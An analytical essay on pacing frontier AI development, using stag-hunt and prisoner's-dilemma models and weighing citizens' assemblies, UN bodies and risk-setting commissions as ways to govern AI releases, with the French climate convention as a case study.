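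Their essay appeared on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. People in the industry call this "pacing the frontier", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, in one country or worldwide. Landemore and Tang argue that company heads can't pace the frontier just by agreeing with one another, because the US and Chinese governments each fear handing the other an advantage. American companies and officials then cite the race with China as their main reason to oppose binding rules at home, an excuse the companies would lose if the race between the two governments ended.

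### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the others then go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the rest will stay. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make frontier models safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

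The essay gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how much trust such a slowdown requires. Two sides each choose whether to pace or race. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and the second is the other side's payoff.

| | Other side paces | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides can keep pacing, or both can keep racing, because neither gains by changing course alone. A side that starts racing alone gets 3 instead of 4, and a side that stops racing alone gets 0 instead of 2.

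Let p be the probability that the other side paces. Pacing yields 4p on average, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better only if 4p > 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of holding back should expect 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though both governments would rather pace together.

A slowdown is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose four companies face the same payoffs and a single racer spoils the slowdown for everyone. Each company then has reason to slow down only if it thinks the chance that all three rivals will do so is above two-thirds. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to slow down, the chance for each must be about 87% or higher, because 0.87³ is about two-thirds.

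Monitoring can raise that confidence and reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If an inspector detects a breach early enough for the cautious side to resume racing and get 2 instead of 0, the expected payoff from pacing is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. This is better than racing whenever there is any chance that the other side will pace. If the warning comes later and the cautious side gets only 1, p must be above one-half. A slow monitor, even a scrupulously fair one, could therefore be less useful than a fast one.

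### If racing alone pays more

If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing pays 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Assurance alone no longer helps, because even a government that is certain its rival is pacing gets 5 from racing and 4 from pacing.

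To prevent a race in this game, the other countries would have to punish the racer. A penalty worth 2, such as the loss of chip supplies, would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into a stag hunt. Repeated play can also help. If the other side responds to a breach by racing in every later round, the cheater gains 1 once and then loses 2 in each of those rounds. This threat works only with monitoring, and it fails if the first breach gives the cheater a lead that nobody can close.

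Landemore and Tang think AI is a stag hunt because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". They are right only if that ruin is likely enough. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, while racing alone is worth 6 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control. If the chance of losing control is one in two, racing alone is worth 3 on average, which is less than restraint, so the game is a stag hunt. If the chance is one in six, racing alone is worth 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is a one in three chance, at which racing alone and restraint are worth the same.

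People who disagree about the danger can therefore disagree about which game the race resembles. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. The first group plausibly sees its situation as a stag hunt. That model fits the two governments less well, since neither has clearly said that it would slow down if the other did. One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to keep the race going, because its rival can't safely slow down alone. Persuading such a government would take evidence about both the danger and its rival's behaviour.

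### Would governments trust the witness?

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point about verification a week before their essay appeared. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported his warning that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

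Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk levels the evaluators test against. Landemore and Tang doubt that this could reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. They propose an assembly "representative of humanity's diversity and independent of frontier labs and national governments".

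This is a sound criticism of company evaluators, but an assembly would solve only part of the problem. Its members couldn't tell from a company's records whether a secret training run was under way, so they would have to rely on inspectors. A government that distrusted the inspectors would get little reassurance from learning that 100 ordinary people trusted them. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. Countries that accept outside inspection of their nuclear plants admit professionals from an agency controlled by its member governments.

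Choosing members would also be difficult. In an assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. American officials might object to the ratio and doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Chinese officials might not let an independent organizer recruit in China. Giving every country the same number of seats would make the two countries equal, but the assembly would no longer mirror the world's population.

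A world assembly could still be useful in a slowdown. It could say publicly how much risk people are willing to accept, which would make it harder for either government to claim that its citizens demand a race. That would put political pressure on governments, but they would probably still want technical proof from inspectors they had some control over.

### A plan in three tiers

Landemore has supported a global assembly since well before the current debate about pacing. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that the UN commission such an assembly to agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote policies for their own countries. They would have left the design to separate groups that included AI leaders, specialists in public participation and former assembly members from rich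 and poor countries. Their model was the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022. It combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with national panels and a multilingual website that drew 5 million visitors.

In August 2026, a month before her essay with Tang, Landemore published a faster version. She would still prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible but fears there isn't time. Her plan therefore has three tiers, and each slower tier can correct the faster one before it.

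1. Chatbots would ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would then turn the answers into a short draft constitution within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. They could change its recommendations and replace reasons written by a model with their own.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

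The first tier relies on the AI companies' reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta reported about the same number for its assistant, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. Landemore argues that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people. She would publish the results by region as well as worldwide. People in Western countries may care more about privacy and caution, for example, while people in Africa and India may care more about development and control over their own data.

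The final document would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners cite and governments face some consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable terms for buying chips. In a prisoner's dilemma, such penalties would matter more than the constitution. But Landemore doesn't explain who would impose them, and a group of countries without the United States would have trouble withholding chips, since American companies design most of the advanced ones.

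The assembly in this plan would decide on values and limits, which assemblies have some experience of doing, while the one in the September essay would serve as a witness and have to watch companies and governments for years. Completing all three tiers would not by itself provide the assurance that a slowdown needs.

### Limits and objections

Landemore concedes that the people who answered would be a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. But she argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women entirely and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. The comparison shows that a flawed start can be improved, but the correction often took more than a century, and she proposed her plan because there may not be that much time to deal with AI.

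Landemore also accepts that AI models are not neutral summarizers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. A single model would also leave little record of how it turned millions of answers into one text. She suggests using several models that debate each other, so that outsiders could see which positions they considered and dropped, though a few companies would still control them all.

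A larger sample does not correct for people the survey fails to reach. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), or roughly 27% of the world. Suppose 60% of people online want a certain limit on AI but only 30% of people offline do. Worldwide support would then be about 52%. A survey of 100 million chatbot users who were typical of people online would put it at 60%, and the margin of error of a hundredth of a percentage point would make that wrong figure look more convincing.

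China is an even more awkward gap because it is one of the two countries whose race the assembly is supposed to slow. OpenAI, Google and Meta have not offered their chatbots in mainland China, so a consultation through those three services would leave out most people there. Landemore appeals to Chinese technology leaders to join, but they would probably need their government's permission.

The companies would also have a conflict of interest. One of the three questions is who should govern AI, and the companies' own products would ask it, summarize the answers and write the first draft. Landemore wants the UN to prevent technology companies from ending up owning the process they started, but the draft might already have set the terms of the discussion by the time the UN was involved. An independent body could reduce this risk by writing the questions and publishing a large sample of the answers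 for others to analyze.

*AI and Democratic Publics* makes the more basic objection that research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's, has focused too much on lotteries and deliberation and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A union or political party can keep up pressure for years, whereas an assembly that has disbanded depends on outside allies, as in Canada. A global assembly would probably need such allies even more, because it would have no world parliament to report to.

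### The 2021 assembly on climate

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which considered the climate crisis. Organizers chose 100 places around the world in a lottery weighted by population, and local groups near each place recruited candidates. A second lottery then picked 100 members, balanced by characteristics such as age, gender and education. They came from 49 countries and met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters.

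The assembly showed that people with very different languages, incomes and schooling could work together on a technical subject. It represented the world less well. With 100 members for nearly 8 billion people, there was one member for about every 79 million, and almost 150 countries had no member. Even if everyone invited had accepted, the margin of error on an evenly divided question would have been about 10 percentage points.

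The members presented a declaration at COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, but the negotiators had no duty to respond to it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang fairly called the assembly a pilot on the sidelines. It is good evidence that a global assembly is practical, but it provides little evidence of whether governments would act on its recommendations.

### The Citizens' Track

Campaigners have since tried to build a more regular link between citizens and UN meetings. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a new global assembly was being set up that would focus first on climate and the COP30 conference later that year. They hoped such an assembly could eventually involve millions of people in the debate about AI. At COP30, campaigners launched a "citizens' track" on climate, and they are now trying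 to do the same for AI.

Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for a public say in how organizations use data, is the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI. About 30 organizations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. None of them is a government. However, a section of the Swiss foreign ministry helped run the first workshop, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (2026). That connection could be valuable because Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

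In March 2026, Connected by Data told a UN consultation that it was working with partners on design options for the track. In *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it asks for the results of local deliberations to reach the UN's new AI meetings, and for the expert discussions there to inform what people do in their own countries.

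Organizers could hold a single world assembly on AI or a network of local ones. A world assembly would produce one set of recommendations, which is easier for diplomats to use, but only a few hundred people could take part. Local assemblies could involve far more people and work in their own languages. But if one group discussed jobs and another discussed surveillance, whoever combined the results would have considerable influence over what the public appeared to want.

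*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies, summarizes the campaign's white paper. In it, the campaign asks funders to pay for both community assemblies and deliberation across borders. It also asks organizers of international meetings to create "docking points", where officials would have to make room for the results of public deliberation and consider them. In September the campaign began designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. If many groups used the same materials and questions, their results would be easier to compare.

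The white paper also claims that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". That is too strong, because no assembly on AI has yet brought rival governments or companies to an agreement they would otherwise have refused.

### What the UN has agreed to

In August 2025 the UN's member states created two bodies on AI, neither of which is a citizens' assembly. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that set them up, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

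The first body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The secretary-general recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the panel publishes a yearly report that summarizes existing research without telling governments what to do.

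The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, which governments have not promised to act on.

Neither body could serve as the witness that Landemore and Tang want. The resolution gives the panel no right to enter a laboratory or test a model, and it limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI, although military advantage is one of the main reasons that governments race to develop it. The panel could still help if officials in Washington and Beijing came to share its view of the danger, because they would then be more likely to understand the race in the same way.

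More than 2,000 people took part in the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, praise its openness but find a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose. They also note that the panel's preliminary report called the methods for evaluating AI systems underdeveloped. Inspectors with access to every laboratory might therefore still disagree about what they found.

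According to the Global Network Initiative, five coalitions of campaign groups complained that the Dialogue included too few women and Indigenous people and gave participants little chance to engage directly with governments. They also asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas. Choosing participants by lottery would address some of these problems, since it doesn't favour people whose employers can pay for a trip to Geneva, but those chosen would still need visas.

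The day after the Dialogue, the Citizens' Track held a workshop in the same UN complex to plan its next steps (Davies, 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*). Holding an event at the UN does not give a campaign official standing there.

Guterres has asked for much more than member states have agreed to. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common standards for frontier AI and common methods for verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither report mentions a citizens' assembly.

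| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel of 40 experts | Member states agreed to it in August 2025 |
| Yearly Global Dialogue | Member states agreed to it in August 2025 |
| Framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Guterres has requested it |
| Common methods to verify the risks of frontier AI | Guterres has requested them |
| A regular place for citizens' deliberations in UN meetings on AI | The Citizens' Track has requested it |
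| A global citizens' assembly on AI, convened by the UN | Landemore and her co-authors have proposed it |

The Citizens' Track could achieve part of its aim without a new resolution. The existing resolution opens the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders", so the co-chairs could put the results of citizens' assemblies on the agenda and refer to them in their summary. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must also lead talks among governments on priorities for AI, which will feed into a review of the UN's wider agreement on digital technology late that year. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, and on what terms. A UN-convened assembly with a formal mandate would need support from governments, and none appears to have proposed one.

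## How the work could be divided between citizens and experts

A citizens' assembly can discuss how much risk from AI people are willing to accept, but it can't inspect a laboratory or respond to an emergency within hours. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore separates four tasks of AI governance and gives assemblies only some of them:

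- Stating values and acceptable risk suits an assembly, because it calls for judgment about common aims and can wait for months of deliberation.
- Diagnosing a technical incident is work for specialists, who are faster and can handle information that would be dangerous if it spread.
- Choosing an emergency response falls to officials, but within limits that an assembly helped to set in advance.
- Reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately goes back to an assembly, which can compare what they did with what the public had asked for.

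The post argues for this division but doesn't test it. Assemblies have little experience of reviewing officials' conduct, but ordinary people do similar work in England, where juries of 7 to 11 people hear evidence about some deaths in custody and decide how the person died. An assembly that reviewed an AI incident would need comparable access to witnesses and records, or it would have to rely on the officials' own account.

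### A release that divides the evaluators

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and two evaluators disagree about whether it would help people make a biological weapon. Under Xiyue's division, an assembly would already have decided how much added risk is acceptable, and a commission would examine the tests and apply that limit. If the commission allowed the release and someone then seemed to be using the model to make a weapon, officials could suspend it the same day. The assembly might already have allowed them to suspend a model for two weeks without a hearing, as long as they published their reasons afterwards. Months later, another assembly would review whether the commission and officials had kept to their limits.

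The commission's evaluators can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to release a model, so their part of the work is not purely technical. Suppose they gave laboratory tasks to 80 people with no training in biology and let half of them use the model. Eight of the 40 people with the model finished, compared with four of the 40 without it. The success rate was twice as high with the model (20% compared with 10%), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to 25.5 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. One evaluator might report no statistically significant effect and recommend release, while another reports that the model probably helps and recommends waiting.

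Two evaluators can read the data the same way and still give opposite advice because they disagree about which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, D the harm from keeping a safe model off the market, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Blocking the release does less harm on average if pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (D + H). If H is nine times D, the commission should block the model once p is above 10%. If H is 99 times D, it should do so once p is above 1%. If both evaluators put p at 5%, the first ratio therefore favors release and the second favors blocking. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face this choice whenever they decide whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough. Biologists can estimate p, but their training doesn't prepare them to decide how many delayed medicines are worth accepting to prevent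 one attack.

An assembly could make that choice, but it would have to set both a limit and a rule for what to do when experts disagree. Suppose it decides that a release may not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than 1 in 100,000. One evaluator estimates the increase at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million. The ordinary average of the two is about 1 in 20,000, which is over the limit. Their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining very small probabilities, is exactly 1 in 100,000, which is within it. Without a rule, the commission could approve or block the model by choosing a formula. The assembly could tell the commission to use the higher estimate, for example, or to wait until a third team has tested the model. Members could decide this without learning anything about how to make a weapon.

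### How assemblies handle expert evidence

CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies can increase their members' knowledge. Larger-scale evidence indicates that a panel can also inform people outside it. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon, a panel of about 20 voters studies a ballot measure for several days and writes a page of findings for the rest of the electorate. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* pooled surveys from every such review, with tens of thousands of respondents and nearly 70,000 answers to true-or-false questions. Reading the panel's page improved voters' knowledge more than reading the official voter guide did. This shows that voters learned the facts the panel selected, but not that the panel selected the right ones.

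The best evidence on how assembly members work with experts comes from the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery drafted measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports the findings of 30 social scientists who observed the sessions and surveyed the members.

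The members relied heavily on experts. Of 65 who answered a survey at the last session, 92% named outside speakers among the most important sources for their opinions. But the organizers did not always explain how they had chosen the speakers or separate academics from advocates, and they ignored several of the members' requests for particular experts. When experts disagreed, they usually spoke in turn and could not challenge one another's evidence. An assembly on AI risk would need to handle such disagreements better, because members who hear conflicting estimates need to find out why they differ.

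The members didn't simply follow the experts. They proposed lowering the motorway speed limit, even though most of the experts had suggested otherwise. They also changed their minds about a higher carbon tax, but probably not because of the evidence. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 respondents supported an increase. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted economists who were discussing the tax, and it never came up again. In the final votes, 57% of the 105 voters wanted to wait five years before even discussing an increase, and 28% were against waiting. The members had an understandable reason for caution, since a planned rise in the tax had helped set off the Yellow Vests protests a year earlier. But researchers who surveyed them only before and after the convention could easily have mistaken the effect of one confrontation for learning.

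The organizers' choices mattered too. They divided the members into five groups concerned with uses of energy, such as housing and transport, which left nuclear power and other questions of energy supply mostly off the agenda. For the final vote, they bundled 150 measures into 44 blocks, and they explained the voting rules only a few hours beforehand. All but one of the blocks passed, most of them with at least 85% of the vote, although each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures. Members who disliked one measure had to accept or reject its whole block, which Giraudet and colleagues think raised the approval rates.

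CAST likewise reports that the format and focus of climate assemblies affect their results, and that policymakers often choose both. An assembly asked how much risk a new model may carry would probably write a different report from one asked whether companies should build such models at all.

### Trust, time and money

The French public liked the convention's proposals better than the convention itself. Giraudet and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in the autumn of 2020, after the convention published its report. More than 65% supported each of the measures the convention wanted to put to a referendum. But only 42% had heard of the convention, and 74% of those doubted that its members were representative. Only 28% were confident that randomly chosen people could deliberate productively on complex issues, yet 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such people with a veto over parliament's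 laws. The last two answers are hard to reconcile unless many respondents trusted parliament even less.

The legitimacy gained from a citizens' assembly seems to depend heavily on whether the government follows its recommendations. In a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, Germann (2022, *Scaling Up*) found that involving a mini-public made decisions look more legitimate, mostly to people with little trust in politics. The gain largely disappeared if the recommendations were not followed, whether it was politicians or voters in a referendum who overruled them. A government that convenes an assembly on AI and then ignores it can therefore expect little gain in legitimacy.

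People who lose an argument may still accept the result if they understand why others disagreed. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, presented 181 online participants with decisions on subjects such as the minimum wage that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' views and listen to their experiences found the decisions more legitimate. The study was small and the decisions had no real consequences, but it is a reason for assemblies to publish members' arguments along with the vote counts.

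Researchers disagree about how far such results extend. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and judged the evidence tentative for most lasting effects on members and for most effects on everyone else. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a more recent summary of 66 studies from 24 countries, is more positive and reports "consistent evidence" that people who merely learn about an assembly become more trusting of government and of one another. However, People Powered is an advocacy organization, and its requirement of at least three supporting studies for each finding doesn't show how many other studies found no effect. The more cautious review is probably the better guide, though newer experiments such as Germann's have filled some of the gaps.

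The French convention was also slow and expensive. The organizers planned six weekends and a budget of €4.5 million. After a transport strike, an extra session and the pandemic, the convention finished four months late and cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per seat. A national assembly can be much cheaper. The UK's climate assembly had just over a tenth of the French budget, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020). But even a cheap assembly needs months to recruit and brief its members, which is too slow for judging each new model, so it would have to set general limits in advance.

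### France's promise of "no filter"

When President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in April 2019, he promised to send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. In return, he asked for proposals ready to put into law, so the organizers provided lawyers to help draft them. Almost no other government has promised as much, but Macron could not keep the promise on his own, because parliament can amend or reject any bill.

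The members submitted 149 proposals in June 2020. A week later, Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a 4% tax on dividends, the lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He later failed to get parliament to agree to a referendum on a different constitutional change. The members had asked for referendums on the two constitutional changes and on criminalising ecocide (severe damage to the environment). They voted against referendums on their technical measures, partly because some thought the public would be less "enlightened" than they had become, which is close to what Lafont fears from mini-publics.

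At least four counts of what happened to the proposals have since appeared. Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, reported the government's own count. *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, which Foulon and Delage wrote for the climate consultancy Carbone 4, compares the proposals with the main bill. *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies* is by Bourdeaud and Ollivier, who write as activists for democratic reform. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) is an independent study made several years later.

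| Who counted | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government, in Natura Sciences | February 2021 | 75 in effect, 71 under way |
| Foulon and Delage | Bill of May 2021 | 18 adopted unchanged, 26 not adopted, the rest in part |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | Climate law of 2021 | 15 effectively implemented |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20% implemented, 51% implemented in modified form |

The government's two figures add up to 146, so it counted every proposal that Macron had not rejected, including ones it had weakened. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train takes less than four hours, but the bill set the limit at two and a half hours. Foulon and Delage say this affected only five routes. One can reasonably call this proposal adopted, partly adopted or abandoned, and most of the difference between the counts comes from such cases.

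The timing of an assessment also matters. DW reported that the climate bill included fewer than half of the proposals, but the government was carrying out others through decrees and the budget. The 2025 study is the most useful of the four because it could take account of what happened after the bill passed and it separates modified proposals from unchanged ones. Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume. The government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. Several proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention, which makes it less likely that the government would have adopted them without it.

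A count of proposals is still a poor guide to emissions, because compulsory home renovation affects them far more than better information about local buses does. The government itself concluded that its measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the intended cut, and France's High Council on Climate thought even that too optimistic.

In February 2021, the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 who answered gave zero on this and many other questions, apparently in protest. Without those zeros, the average would still have been low, at about 4.2. The same members gave 7.6 out of 10 when asked how far citizens' assemblies can improve democracy.

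A government that convened an assembly on AI could avoid part of this dispute by promising to publish each recommendation beside the version it adopted, if any, and to explain any changes. Changes to a limit on risk would be easier to spot than changes to 149 proposals, since anyone could see that 1 in 100,000 had become 1 in 10,000. But the government could weaken the limit less visibly by changing how the commission estimates risk.

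### The People's AI Constitution Council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, selected by lottery to choose the rules AI models follow. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would pick three sets of rules, called model constitutions, from submissions by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public. A submission from the public would need 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the federal office that tests models, would check the submissions for serious gaps and study how models trained on each one behaved, but the Council would make the choice. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three constitutions.

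Choosing between finished texts is a realistic task for 100 people, and more people would get to read a whole constitution than in Anthropic's experiment with the public. But the result depends on who writes the texts. If a company submits its existing constitution and the Council picks it, the company doesn't have to change anything. The signature requirement also favours organized groups.

The proposal does not specify how the Council would vote, and the voting method could determine whether the three constitutions offer any real choice. If each member votes for three texts, 51 like-minded members can choose all three. Under the single transferable vote, a proportional system in which members rank the texts, any 26 members who rank the same text first can ensure it is chosen. That would protect minorities better, though each company could still pick whichever constitution suited it.

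The constitutions would stay in force for two years. If changes in models made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments. Recalling the Council would be faster than convening a new assembly, but its members would have to wait for CAISI to decide that there was a problem.

**Secrecy and briefings.** The texts would be public, so members could do most of their work without seeing secrets. They would depend heavily on CAISI, which would test the candidates and probably also prepare the members' training material with experts from government and industry. Some of those experts could work for companies whose constitutions were among the candidates. Members should at least be able to call their own witnesses, as members of citizens' assemblies usually can, unlike English jurors.

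Any developer could refuse the constitutions and give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. The incentive is weaker for companies that sell mostly to consumers or abroad. The government could also drop the requirement, especially if a president had introduced it by executive order.

The Council would have no role in the disputed release. A constitution can require a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone still has to judge whether users can get around those refusals and how much damage they could then do.

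### An assembly that sets limits for a commission

The four-task division suggests a design that does cover the release. A legislature would convene an assembly, for example every two years, to recommend how much risk a release may carry, what benefits could justify more risk, and what the commission should do when evaluators disagree. The legislature would put the limits into law, and the commission would turn those limits into tests and apply the tests to each model. A later assembly would examine a sample of the commission's decisions before recommending new limits.

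This puts the slow work before the release, so the commission could decide within weeks. The commission could examine classified results and trade secrets that the assembly never sees. For the review, though, a few assembly members might need security clearance, or an independent judge could check that the commission's public summary matched its files.

Members would still need help to understand what a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 means. Organizers could have rival teams of experts brief members and question each other, which the French convention rarely did. They could also run parallel assemblies, as Spada and Peixoto suggest, with a different briefing team for each. If one assembly recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 1,000, the legislature would know that the limit depended more on the briefing than on the public's values.

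The legislature could ignore the assembly by refusing to enact its limits, and the commission could do so less visibly by lowering an estimate from just above a limit to just below it. Published reasons and the later review would make lowering an estimate this way harder but not impossible.

The old Danish Board of Technology also combined a permanent body with citizen panels, but it had no power over companies, and its panels had no ongoing role in its decisions. DemocracyNext's *From projects to permanence* calls for writing assemblies into law or parliamentary rules so that they don't depend on political will at one moment. This would let each assembly check what happened to the last one's recommendations, although a parliament can repeal such a law, as Denmark's did.

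A similar arrangement could govern the data that developers use for training. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which a random selection of the people affected decides whether an organization may use their data and on what conditions. The paper proposes them partly because almost nobody reads consent notices, and partly because companies often reuse data for AI long after collecting it. The design is hypothetical, and Lafont's objection applies to it especially strongly, because a person who would have refused would have to accept the assembly's consent.

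### Citizens with seats on the commission

A legislature could instead put citizens on the commission. For example, six of its nine members could be experts and three could be chosen by lottery. The citizens would take part in every decision, so no decision would have to wait for an assembly. They could read the secret test results and question the evaluators directly.

Three citizen members can't represent a country, however. If 60% of the public wants strict limits and a plain lottery fills the seats, there is about a 35% chance that most of the citizen members will want lax ones. Security checks would make them less representative still. They would also rely on the commission's staff and expert members for nearly all their information, and over a long term they might come to think like these colleagues. Short terms would prevent this but leave them inexperienced. On the French convention's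 governing committee, the two citizen members changed at every session, while the other members served throughout.

If the six experts agreed, they could outvote the three citizens. If the experts split three to three, as they might over the disputed model, the citizens would decide. Leaving the decision to the citizens is defensible if the experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but much less defensible if they disagree about whether a laboratory test was sound. The commission could separate the two questions by having the experts publish a range of estimates before all nine members vote on the release.

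The citizens' votes could bind a company, which an assembly's recommendations can't do. For a US federal commission, however, a lottery could probably only propose names, because the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss the citizen members. An advisory seat would avoid most of these legal problems, and its holder could still have a right to publish a dissent and get a written answer from the commission.
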